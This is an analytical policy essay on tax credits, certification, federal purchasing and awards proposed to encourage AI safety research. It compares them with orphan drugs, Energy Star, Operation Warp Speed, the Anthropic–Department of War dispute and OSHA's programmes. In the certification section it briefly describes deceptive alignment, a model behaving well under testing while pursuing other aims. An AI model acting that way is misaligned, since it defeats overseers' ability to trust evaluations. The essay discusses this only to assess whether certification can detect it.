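Arbel argues that the orphan drug credit solved "an allocation problem". Drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He hopes a credit for safety research would do the same when a research director at an AI company decides what the next team of engineers or cluster of chips will work on.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel develop the idea in their law review article. They had circulated an earlier version, which Arbel (2025) lists on his website as *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, reviewed that draft in some detail. Companies would get the credit for spending that they could document in any of several categories:

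- training staff to design secure systems
- research on alignment, which means getting a system to behave as its developers intend
- testing whether a system withstands deliberate attacks
- research on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model reaches its decisions

The draft adds faster tax write-offs for safety investments, direct research subsidies, and credits for people who buy AI that meets recognised standards. It also includes penalties, which Arbel's essay leaves out. A company would pay a tax surcharge if it released a system that caused foreseeable harm, for example to critical infrastructure. A company whose AI had a serious safety failure would also have to return tax benefits it had already received, which tax lawyers call recapture. The government would spend the proceeds on independent safety research and better safety tests.

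The penalties seem to have become less prominent over time. The draft's abstract, on TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* page, lists "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance" as one of four mechanisms. The 2026 article's abstract lists three and mentions recapture but no surcharge. In his essay, Arbel describes catalytic regulation as designed "not to punish deviation but to reward attention and care".

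He had a political reason to leave the surcharge out. A tax on companies that fail to meet a safety standard is very close to a mandate and would face the same opposition. Recapture is easier to defend because a company accepts the condition when it claims the credit.

But recapture is a weak deterrent. A company that had received $10 million would repay at most $10 million, whether its system did $20 million of damage or $20 billion. A company that had never claimed the credit would repay nothing, so a developer that expected an accident might not apply. Those that did apply would have a new reason to keep quiet about failures. It would also be harder to establish that repayment was due than under the orphan drug proposal, which would have companies repay the credit when their drugs succeeded. High sales are easy to see in a company's accounts, while officials and AI companies could argue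 for years over whether an incident was a serious safety failure.

According to a review by Harpaz (2026), a later paper by Eyal-Cohen on recapture ends with a model law that ties innovation incentives to a company's environmental, social and governance record, with "measured and predictable" repayment. A law that set out in advance which events would trigger repayment would avoid some of those arguments.

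Someone would also have to check companies' claims. Arbel says the article designs "attestation and audit mechanisms" for this. According to the draft summary on his website, companies would have to keep detailed records of their safety work, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, would examine them using its experience with ordinary research credits and whatever industry benchmarks emerge. Narotzki notes that the tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI and might need extensive retraining or outside help.

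### What a 25% credit would buy

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a simpler credit, with no surcharges or recapture. Its two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, sets the credit at 25% of spending on qualifying research and ends it after ten years unless Congress renews it. A company would have to publish its findings, with exceptions for security, maintain a public policy on how it assesses and manages risks, and spend more on this research than it had the year before.

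In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the proposal for ARI with a fictional developer, Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He calculates a quarter of that spending, $10 million, but then calls it the "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income, which would be a much smaller benefit than a $10 million tax credit.

At the federal rate of 21%, Matrix would owe $210 million in tax. A $10 million credit would reduce that to $200 million. Exempting $10 million of its income would reduce it only to $207.9 million, saving Matrix $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent on the research. ARI presumably means a true credit, since it calls it a credit in its memo, but the legislation would have to make this clear.

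The rule about the previous year matters even more. Haykel writes that it ensures the credit pays for new research "rather than subsidizing existing investments". But in his example, Matrix gets 25% of the full $40 million it spends. If it had spent $38 million the year before, the government would give it $10 million for increasing its research by $2 million. Congress could instead give the credit only on the increase, which would cost $0.5 million.

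| What the government gives Matrix | Cost to the government | Lowest possible cost per additional dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on all $40 million | $10 million | $5.00 |
| Tax exemption for $10 million of income | $2.1 million | $1.05 |
| 25% credit on the $2 million increase | $0.5 million | $0.25 |

The last column assumes that Matrix would have spent none of the extra $2 million without the incentive. If Matrix had planned to spend that money anyway, the government would get nothing for its money under any of the three rules. Once Matrix's spending passes its baseline, a credit on the increase pays it 25 cents for each further dollar, the same as a credit on the total, but costs the government a twentieth as much.

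Even a credit on the increase could waste money in an industry growing this fast. If Matrix had already decided to raise its safety budget from $38 million to $60 million, it would collect $5.5 million for doing what it had planned. With a one-year baseline, companies could also gain by shifting spending between years. Matrix could alternate between spending $30 million and $46 million, averaging $38 million a year with no lasting increase. In each $46 million year, it could claim $11.5 million under a credit on the total, or $4 million under a credit on the increase. Congress could make this harder by using the average of several earlier years as the baseline.

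Tax credits in other fields have often produced modest additional spending. *The effects on clinical trial activity of direct funding and taxation policy interventions made by government*, a systematic review, cites an evaluation of the generous research incentive that Australia introduced in 1985. The incentive induced companies to invest about $1.67 million more for every $10 million of expenditure, which is considered high, according to the review.

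A 25% credit would also be too small for some of the research that most needs help. In the earlier example of five competing AI companies, a safety method cost $10 million to develop but saved its inventor only $4 million. The credit would be worth $2.5 million, so the inventor would still lose $3.5 million. The credit would change a company's decision only on projects that were already close to paying for themselves.

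Yin's finding about the rarest diseases also suggests that the credit would have the least effect on research into catastrophic risks, which earns almost nothing. Companies would probably do more of the safety work that customers pay for, such as making a model reliable. ARI's publication rule would at least let everyone use the results, though it would also make it even harder for companies to profit from their research.

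### Losses, relabelling and the missing endpoint

A tax credit gives no immediate benefit to a company that owes no tax. This matters in AI, where a young developer may spend more than it earns for years while established companies such as Google and Microsoft make large profits. Drug companies can carry the orphan drug credit forward to a later year, but that does little for a company that needs cash now.

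Haykel answers in a footnote that Congress could make the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable. With a refundable credit, the government would pay Matrix $10 million in cash even if Matrix owed no tax. With a transferable one, Matrix could sell the credit to a profitable company, probably for somewhat less than $10 million. Either would work, but a refundable credit is effectively a cash grant, and some legislators who would vote for a tax cut might not vote to send money to AI companies.

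A more serious problem is that companies could relabel ordinary product development as safety research. The ARI memo lists eight kinds of qualifying research, including alignment, transparency, data privacy, fairness and "Human-AI Collaboration". Much of this research also improves products. For example, a company that trains a chatbot to follow instructions is working on alignment, but it would have to do that anyway to sell the chatbot.

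Arbel accepts that safety research is hard to distinguish from general development. But he argues that AI companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially given the risk to their reputations.

This argument is persuasive about diverting money but not about relabelling. A company can read the rules generously and describe an existing project as safety research without reassigning any staff. Yin estimates that drug companies relabelled at least a tenth of the extra trials, under a much clearer rule. The credit might be small compared with an AI company's budget, but $10 million is still enough to justify the paperwork. Paying only for increases in safety spending would limit the cost, though a company could still create an increase by relabelling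 a little more each year.

The comparison with orphan drugs is also weaker because AI safety research has no equivalent of drug approval. A drug company must eventually persuade the FDA that its drug is safe and effective before selling it, but no agency decides whether an interpretability method works.

According to Narotzki, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel acknowledge the difference but reply that waiting for perfect measures would only favour capabilities. They say the government should start with broad categories of spending it can verify and refine them as the field matures. They have a point, because even the orphan drug credit pays for trials whether or not the drug succeeds. An auditor could check that a company had hired the researchers and used the computing time it claimed for, without judging what they discovered.

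The government could not easily tell whether the AI credit was working. Yin could judge the Orphan Drug Act because trade publications listed every trial and the disease it was for, and the government could count the drugs that reached patients. Haykel suggests that outsiders could assess the AI credit from the research that companies publish. That would help, but a company can publish many papers of little value, and companies might keep some of the most important work secret for security reasons. Before passing a credit, Congress would do well to decide what to count and to start collecting those figures a year or two early to have a baseline.

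### Whether Congress has acted

Congress does not appear to have enacted either proposal. ARI began lobbying Republicans in March 2025 to include its credit in that year's large budget bill. Axios reported that legislators would probably accept financial incentives more easily than new rules on AI, in which Republicans had almost no interest. The bill became law that summer, apparently without the credit. In September the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether, before 2029, the United States or Britain would enact a tax incentive for companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. It noted that no such legislation had got beyond the proposal stage.

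ARI had good reason to choose the budget bill, because the Senate can pass tax measures by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that this makes tax legislation more viable than most other ways of regulating AI when Congress is deadlocked.

The procedure works equally well for taxes on AI companies, which legislators were discussing by mid-2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren had called for an AI tax that accounted for data centres' energy use, and Virginia's legislature had approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to their electricity consumption. Unlike a safety credit, these taxes would raise revenue rather than reduce it.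 An electricity tax is also easier to administer because utilities already measure each data centre's consumption, although they cannot tell how much of it is for AI.

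## Incentives for buyers: energy labels, vaccine contracts and AI purchasing

A credit for research lowers a developer's costs but gives customers no reason to choose the safer product. Arbel would therefore reward buyers as well. He models a tax credit for users of certified AI on American incentives for energy-efficient appliances, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the government's COVID-19 vaccine programme, as a precedent for favouring safe AI companies in federal purchasing. The appliance label shows how easily a company can get a reward without earning it. The vaccine contracts avoided this problem largely because everyone knew in advance what a successful vaccine had to do. AI safety has no such test, and in 2026 the US military pressed a developer to drop limits that the developer regarded as safety measures.

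### The energy label, the tax credits and the legal minimum

Energy Star is a voluntary label for products that use relatively little energy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced it in 1992 for computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy joined the programme in 1996. By 2009, more than 2,400 manufacturers had qualified over 40,000 models. *Energy Star Program* (2010), an investigation by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that a product generally had to be 10% to 25% more efficient than the federal minimum to qualify.

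The federal minimum is a mandate, and it existed alongside the label and several financial incentives.

| Instrument around 2009 | What a product needed | If it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum efficiency standard | To meet the federal minimum for its type | The manufacturer could not legally sell it |
| Energy Star label | To beat the minimum, usually by 10% to 25% | The manufacturer sold it without the label |
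| Tax credit for homeowners | To qualify as an efficient home improvement | The buyer got no credit, which was otherwise 30% of the cost, up to $1,500 in total |
| State rebate | To carry the Energy Star label | The buyer paid full price |
| Tax credit for manufacturers | To meet a level set by Congress and come from an American factory | The manufacturer got no credit |
| Federal purchasing rule | To have the label or a similar federal designation | Agencies normally had to buy something else |

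Arbel does not separate the effects of mandatory standards from those of rewards. He writes that American "energy-efficiency standards" shaped manufacturing around the world, but he attributes this to tax credits. A Korean company might have redesigned its refrigerators to earn an energy label or to get its customers a rebate. It might also have done so because it could not otherwise sell them in the United States, in which case the example supports mandates rather than rewards. The tax credit for manufacturers can't have changed what factories in Korea or China made, since it covered only appliances made in America.

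Foreign companies took part in the programme. The Department of Energy investigated the Chinese company Haier over four freezer models that may have used more energy than Haier had reported, and it argued with the Korean company LG over how to test refrigerators. But the Haier investigation concerned both the legal minimum for efficiency and the label, so it doesn't show which mattered more to the company.

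In 2009 Congress gave the states nearly $300 million for rebates on Energy Star appliances. Much of the money probably went to people who would have bought an efficient product anyway. Someone whose refrigerator had just broken needed a new one regardless, and might have chosen an efficient model to save on electricity. Research on appliance rebates has generally found that most claimants would have bought an efficient model without the rebate. If that is true of 70 of every 100 people who claim a $100 rebate, the government spends $10,000 to sell 30 additional efficient refrigerators, or about $333 for each.

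Congress has since abolished the main credit for efficient home improvements, so nothing installed after 2025 qualifies. It did so in the budget bill that Americans for Responsible Innovation had hoped would include its AI safety credit. The label outlasted the credit, although the Trump administration drew up plans in 2025 to close the programme. An AI developer deciding whether to spend years qualifying for a reward would have to consider that a later Congress might abolish it.

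### Fifteen products that did not exist

In 2009 GAO tested how hard it was to get the Energy Star label. Its investigators invented four companies, with websites and rented mailboxes, and applied for certification of 20 fictitious products. The programme approved 15 and rejected two. It had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

One of the 15 products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and nobody questioned its claimed efficiency. Another was a heat pump, supposedly more efficient than any on the programme's list, that would have qualified buyers for federal tax credits and state rebates. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Real companies later found two of the fake companies on the list of Energy Star partners and contacted them, wanting to buy their products.

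Energy Star relied mostly on manufacturers' own claims and required outside verification for only four of the 20 products. For two of these, the applicant had to use a firm that Energy Star had chosen, and the check worked. For another, the investigators got past the check by supplying their own certification that the product met an ozone safety standard. An AI certifier would be wise to choose the testers itself.

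Energy Star officials replied that they tested some products already on sale and that manufacturers reported each other's violations. GAO did not examine how well this worked, but noted that competitors' complaints had led to the dispute over LG's refrigerators. AI companies could partly police each other, because anyone can buy a subscription to a rival's model and attack it, but they could not see how the rival had trained the model or what precautions it took internally.

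EPA's own inspector general had warned in 2007 that there was no evidence self-certification was effective. The programme made major changes only after the embarrassing story of the alarm clock, 18 years after the programme began. Wendt reported in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that it was revamping its standards and certification process. From 2011 manufacturers had to have their products tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by an independent body before they could use the label.

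### A 10% credit for using certified AI

Arbel suggests a credit of, say, 10% on each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies usually charge. Suppose two developers offer an accounting firm equally good models for $200,000 a year. If only one model is certified, the credit reduces its cost to $180,000, and the other developer would have to cut its price by 10% to compete. Or the certified developer could raise its price to about $222,000 before the firm would save money by switching. Certification would be worth up to about a tenth of a developer's sales to American taxpayers, which could pay for a lot of safety work.

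The credit would also go to many firms that did not change their behaviour. Suppose that 100 firms each have a $200,000 bill, that 80 of them already use certified models, and that the credit persuades another 10 to switch. The government would pay 90 firms $20,000 each, or $1.8 million in total. Each switch would therefore cost the government $180,000, almost as much as a firm's whole bill.

This calculation is a little unfair to Arbel, because a developer that improves its model to get certified makes it safer for all its customers, including the 80 firms that would have bought it anyway. The credit's value depends mostly on whether developers do safety work they would not otherwise have done. If the certifier asks only for what the leading developers already do, the credit becomes a 10% subsidy for using AI. This is likely, at least at first, because Arbel plans to begin with common-sense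 requirements.

Appliance buyers also had their own reason to look for the label, because it helped them lower their utility bills. Energy Star reported saving consumers more than $19 billion on those bills in 2008. An accounting firm gains much less from a safety certificate because many safeguards protect other people, so without the credit the firm would have little reason to look for one.

### What a certifier could measure

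Arbel wants AI certification to cover robustness to adversarial inputs, safeguards against autonomous misuse, interpretability of core reasoning, and resistance to deceptive alignment. These qualities are much less tangible than a refrigerator's electricity use, which a laboratory can measure by running the appliance for a day.

Testers can partly measure robustness today. They can attack a model with a fixed set of tricks and count how often they work, although the result goes out of date when somebody invents a new trick or the developer updates the model. They can also check whether a developer has safeguards against misuse and try to get around them.

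Interpretability is harder, because researchers have no agreed measure of how well they understand a model's reasoning. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many federal agencies, avoided the problem in its 2026 rules for AI contracts. Suppliers of models that work in several steps must provide a summary of the steps the system records, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, but they do not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

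Deceptive alignment is the hardest problem to rule out through certification. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during testing while having other aims, so a good test result is weak evidence that a model doesn't have the problem. Appliance testers faced a simpler version of this. According to GAO, Consumer Reports and officials at the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy test results.

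In the draft that Narotzki reviewed, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel proposed tying the buyers' credit to standards set by bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The best-known AI standards from these bodies mainly describe how an organisation should manage risk, not how safe its models have to be. A certifier could check that a company followed them, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes also consisted of management practices, and companies that adopted them improved no faster than those that didn't.

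A sensible certificate would cover much less than Arbel wants. It could certify that independent testers had attacked a particular version of a model in specified ways, and that the developer had fixed the flaws they found. This would be useful but would leave out the risks that worry safety researchers most.

### Whether foreign developers would adapt

Arbel argues that the credit would give the United States leverage over foreign AI companies, as he thinks appliance credits did with foreign manufacturers. A foreign developer with many paying customers in America would probably seek certification. But it could sell a certified version in America and a less safe one elsewhere, which is much cheaper to do with software than with refrigerators. A company that lets anyone download its model for free would gain little directly, because the credit is 10% of what customers pay.

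Politics is probably the greater obstacle, because Congress seems very unlikely to pay Americans to use Chinese AI. The first draft of GSA's contract rules, in March 2026, banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). GSA dropped the ban after the industry objected, but contractors must still use American systems as much as they can. If Congress excluded Chinese models from the credit, their developers would have no reason to adapt to it, and Arbel's international argument would fail in the most important case.

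### How Operation Warp Speed shared the risk

A drug company normally waits for a vaccine to succeed in trials before producing large quantities, because the stock is worthless if the vaccine fails. In 2020, waiting would have led to many deaths. Through Operation Warp Speed, the government took on some of the financial risk, which persuaded companies to start production early.

The US government paid for much of Moderna's research and trials and also ordered doses. Pfizer paid to develop its own vaccine. In July 2020, Pfizer and its partner BioNTech agreed to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, which the government would pay only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and the companies delivered it.

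These two kinds of contract divide the risk differently. Suppose a company must spend $600 million on trials and production for a vaccine that has a 50% chance of working. If it would sell $1 billion of a successful vaccine, its expected revenue is $500 million. That is $100 million less than it must spend, so it probably won't go ahead. The government could promise to buy $1.4 billion of the vaccine if it works. This would raise the company's expected revenue to $700 million, enough to justify the project, though the company would still lose $600 million if the vaccine failed.

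The government could instead pay half the costs in advance. The company would then risk only $300 million for an average revenue of $500 million, but taxpayers would lose the other $300 million if the vaccine failed. A purchase promise costs them nothing in that case, so it is a better bargain when a company can afford the risk, which smaller companies often can't.

A promise like this works only if both sides agree beforehand what counts as success. In June 2020, before the large American trials began, the FDA said it expected a vaccine to prevent disease, or make it less severe, in at least 50% of the people who received it. Because the FDA decided whether a vaccine met this requirement, neither the company nor the officials buying the doses could lower it to save a contract.

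Arbel describes the programme as the use of purchasing power "as a regulatory lever". But companies already needed the FDA's permission to supply a vaccine, so the contracts helped them meet an existing legal requirement sooner rather than replacing one.

### The AI Safety Charter

Arbel's proposed AI Safety Charter is less like these contracts than he suggests. Companies that demonstrated "safety leadership" would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance, and government data for safety research. The government would favour these companies over other suppliers, but it would not order a safety product in advance or promise to pay for one that passed a test.

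Some of these benefits could be valuable. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went through 18 months of vetting before the military cleared it to support Top Secret work. If the Charter had halved that time, the company could have competed for classified contracts nine months sooner. Government data, on cyberattacks for example, might also help developers test for dangers they can't study well from public sources.

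Simpler compliance is an odd reward for safety. There is little federal AI law to simplify, and if Congress passes more, the companies most likely to qualify for the Charter will be those with the most powerful models. With fewer officials checking, a company that was careful when it joined might become less careful later.

The greatest weakness of using AI purchasing to reward "safety leadership" is that the term has no measurable threshold like the 50% efficacy the FDA set for COVID-19 vaccines. Officials would have to decide who was leading, and companies would lobby them, as carmakers lobbied over crash-test ratings.

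A closer copy of Operation Warp Speed would pay for a particular advance. The government could, for example, promise $50 million for a method that detects at least 90% of the faults that independent testers have hidden in a set of AI models, with few false alarms. It could then give the method to every developer. The inventor would get paid even though rivals could use its work, which solves the appropriability problem, and taxpayers would owe nothing if nobody succeeded. Companies would know what they had to do to earn the money, though the test would need updating because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

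### Anthropic and the Department of War

Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) to show that federal purchasing matters "even for market-leading AI labs". It does, but the dispute also shows that the government can use its purchasing power to weaken a company's own safety limits.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used its model, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order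 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Department exclude it from military contracts. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

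Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Department then designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Department holds that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Department. He also argued that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation and cause it to fail. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed a brief supporting the Department. Joel Thayer, an AFPI fellow, argued that a company may decline the government's business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

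Anthropic agreed that the Department makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave. Anthropic also said that dropping them would contradict its values. It repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

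The courts have so far disagreed about what the government did next. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one of the two designations, along with the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are equally hard to inspect.

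On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for the Department to designate Anthropic after the company refused the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the two laws are worded differently. The majority held that the law in this case applies to a supplier that could "manipulate" its software, even without malicious intent, and that it covered Anthropic because the company had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. The firm warns that this reasoning could apply to many other contractors.

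On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). At the start of December the court had apparently not decided, and the designation remained in force. Contractors may have to identify where they use Claude in government work and stop using it there if the Department tells them to.

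Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the Department would not have to buy from it. Judge Lin accepted that the government can choose its own AI supplier, and National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* stresses this point for other contractors. The Department could keep buying only from companies that accept "any lawful use". That ordinary preference may discourage developers from setting limits more than the blacklisting does, because the courts are much less likely to stop it.

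Exclusion also seems to have been a much stronger incentive than the original contract. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, whereas Anthropic claims that the designation has cost it billions in lost business, though it had an interest in making that figure large. The exclusion did not deter investors, who bought $81.3 billion of shares when Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. A smaller developer might not have been able to refuse.

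The dispute shows that officials could apply the Charter differently depending on their views of safety, a problem Arbel doesn't address. Hegseth treated Anthropic's two limits as a danger to the military, but an official who shared the company's view of autonomous weapons might count them as safety leadership. For the Charter to reward safety consistently, Congress would have to define safety in law and let a body that doesn't buy AI decide who qualifies, as the FDA did for vaccines.

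### Federal rules for buying AI

GSA's first draft of its AI contract rules went in the same direction as the Department of War. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode the supplier's conflicting terms. GSA retreated from that licence in its June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

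The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers purchases in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a material feature and directly handles government data. Suppliers must give the government reasonable means to oversee the model and intervene in its operation. They must report within 72 hours any security incident that may affect government data, and they cannot train models on that data unless the contract allows it, MeriTalk reports.

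These requirements mostly protect government data and would do little to prevent a catastrophe. But GSA put them into effect about seven months after its first draft, without a vote in Congress, while the federal braking rule will take at least six years from proposal to deadline. For a company that wants federal contracts, GSA's conditions work much like a mandate, and they may be a more practical first step than a Charter with special privileges.

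GSA could withdraw the rules just as quickly, because it issued them as a temporary departure from its normal regulations. They remain policy only until GSA rescinds them or completes a formal rulemaking. Some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice, according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026).

They have some reason to worry, because officials keep much discretion. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can also suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed a suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, but the final version has no such limit. An agency that disliked a developer's safety restrictions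 could therefore stop using its model without designating the company a risk.

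## Awards and public recognition for safety

Prestige is the cheapest of Arbel's four rewards. He thinks status motivates companies at least as strongly as money does, and that its effects tend to outlast the government's initial push. He also argues that prestige is hard to fake, because no lab could keep topping a public leaderboard without real technical achievement. His evidence comes from two American programmes, a prize for well-run organisations and a flag for safe workplaces. However, the best-known study of the prize did not measure the effect of prestige, and some workplaces kept their flag after workers had died there. AI researchers care about rankings, but many of the tests a safety leaderboard might use mostly measure how capable a model is.

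### The Baldrige award

Congress created the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award in 1987, when American companies were losing markets to foreign competitors. The president presents it, and winners receive no money. Congress hoped that companies would improve their products partly "for the pride of recognition" and partly for profit. The programme also publishes criteria for running an organisation well, which anyone can use, and its examiners give applicants feedback. At first only businesses could apply. Schools and health care providers became eligible in 1999, and nonprofits and government bodies in 2006.

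The number of businesses applying for the award fell from 106 in 1991 to 12 in 2010, three of them manufacturers. Health care organisations made 54 of the 83 applications in 2010. The decline counts against Arbel's claim that the effects of prestige persist, though a company can follow the award's criteria without applying. According to NIST's *Baldrige Program Impacts*, related programmes still evaluate more than 1,000 organisations a year.

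### The 820-to-1 ratio

Arbel cites an estimate that the award's benefits were roughly 820 times its costs. The estimate comes from a study for NIST by Link and Scott (2011), *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program*. They surveyed the 273 organisations that had applied between 2007 and 2010, and 45 replied.

The survey asked each organisation to imagine that the Baldrige criteria had never existed. It then asked how much more the organisation would have spent to become equally well run, how much less its customers would have valued its products beyond the price they paid, and how much lower its annual earnings would have been. Organisations answered the last two questions as a percentage of their sales. The smallest box above zero was 5% to 10%, so anyone who thought the difference was 1% had to write that in.

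Against the benefits, Link and Scott counted the cost of running the programme since 1988, including the time its examiners gave, and the cost of applying. They converted everything to 2010 values at 7% a year, so a dollar of benefit in 1991 counted as $3.62.

| For the 45 organisations | Value in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Benefit: money saved on developing their own methods | $0.75 billion |
| Benefit: extra value to customers | $26.2 billion |
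| Benefit: extra earnings | $178.6 billion |
| Cost: running the whole programme | $0.46 billion |
| Cost: applying for the award | $0.12 billion |

Dividing the benefits by the costs gives a ratio of 351 to 1. To reach 820, Link and Scott assumed that the organisations that didn't reply had benefited as much, in proportion to their sales, as those that did. This is doubtful, because organisations that had gained a lot were probably more willing to fill in the survey.

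Most of the benefit also seems to come from a single answer. Extra earnings jump from $58.5 million in 1990 to $17.3 billion in 1991, then fall in equal steps until 1995, as Link and Scott assumed each organisation's extra profit would. The pattern suggests one very large company whose benefits began in 1991. The extra value to customers did not change that year, so the company apparently thought the criteria had earned it billions without benefiting its customers. With interest, those earnings come to about $172 billion, or 84% of all the benefits in the study. Without them, the ratio for the 45 organisations falls from 351 to about 58.

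Link and Scott call the answers "entirely credible" and consider the ratio conservative, because it compares the programme's whole cost with the benefits to recent applicants alone. This is fair, because other organisations use the criteria too. But they also count every dollar of extra earnings as a gain to society, when some of it probably came from competitors that lost sales. Their narrowest estimate, which includes only the money saved on developing other methods, is 3 to 1. It is much safer, but still depends on guesses about what would have happened without the criteria. The journal version, Link and Scott (2012), *On the social value of quality*, puts the ratio between 351 and 820 to 1, though NIST still advertises only the higher figure.

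Even a perfect version of this study would not support Arbel's argument, because it examined what would have happened without the criteria, not without the award. A company that followed the criteria but never applied might have gained almost as much. Arbel writes that the gains came mainly from improvements that firms made in pursuit of recognition, but the survey did not separate the effect of wanting recognition from the effect of good advice. The programme may well have been worth its cost, but the ratio does not show whether a medal changes what companies do.

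### A flag for safe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, started its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. A factory or other site that qualifies gets a flag and a listing on OSHA's website. OSHA also stops inspecting it routinely, although inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. Because sites get fewer inspections as well as recognition, the programmes don't test the effect of prestige alone.

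Arbel reports that injury rates at member sites are about 50% below industry averages. In OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates*, the figure for most members is 53%. But a site must already have a rate below its industry's average to join, so members would have below-average rates even if the programmes had no effect.

Suppose an industry has ten warehouses of equal size. Five are careful and have two injuries a year for every 100 workers, and five are careless and have six. The industry average is four. Three of the careful warehouses join the programme, and no warehouse's injury rate changes. OSHA can still truthfully announce that the programme's members have injury rates 50% below the industry average.

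Now suppose the programme works and the three members reduce their rate from 2 to 1.5. The industry average falls to 3.85, so OSHA announces that members are 61% below it. The programme actually cut their rate by 25%, but a researcher could find this only by comparing the members with the two careful warehouses that stayed out.

OSHA had not made that comparison when Congress's auditors examined the programmes. According to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), its officials saw no need to evaluate the programmes further because they considered members' low injury rates the best measure of success. OSHA had earlier paid the polling company Gallup to study the programmes, but only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. OSHA still makes the mistake of treating members' low injury rates as proof of success. It estimates that members avoided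 3,605 injuries in 2024 compared with what their industries' rates would predict.

The reported rates were also unreliable. GAO compared the rates sites had reported with those OSHA staff found on their visits, and the two differed at 35% of the sites with both figures. One site had reported no injuries when its true rate was 1.7 per 100 workers. Some employees told the auditors that managers used the programmes' requirements to pressure them not to report injuries, so rewarding low injury rates can reduce reporting without making anyone safer.

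Sites rarely lost their status. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. Five of those sites withdrew, OSHA put another five on probation for a year, and 17 remained members until their next scheduled review. Three people died in separate accidents at one of the 17. Another received seven serious safety violations in connection with a death and kept its place in the top tier, which OSHA reserves for sites that "successfully protect employees from fatality, injury, and illness". Twelve percent of all member sites had at least one injury rate above the industry average.

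OSHA was trying to expand the programmes at the time. It gave its regional offices targets for new members, which left officials with little reason to expel existing ones. The number of sites more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, to 2,174. In 2008 OSHA also made the injury requirement easier to meet.

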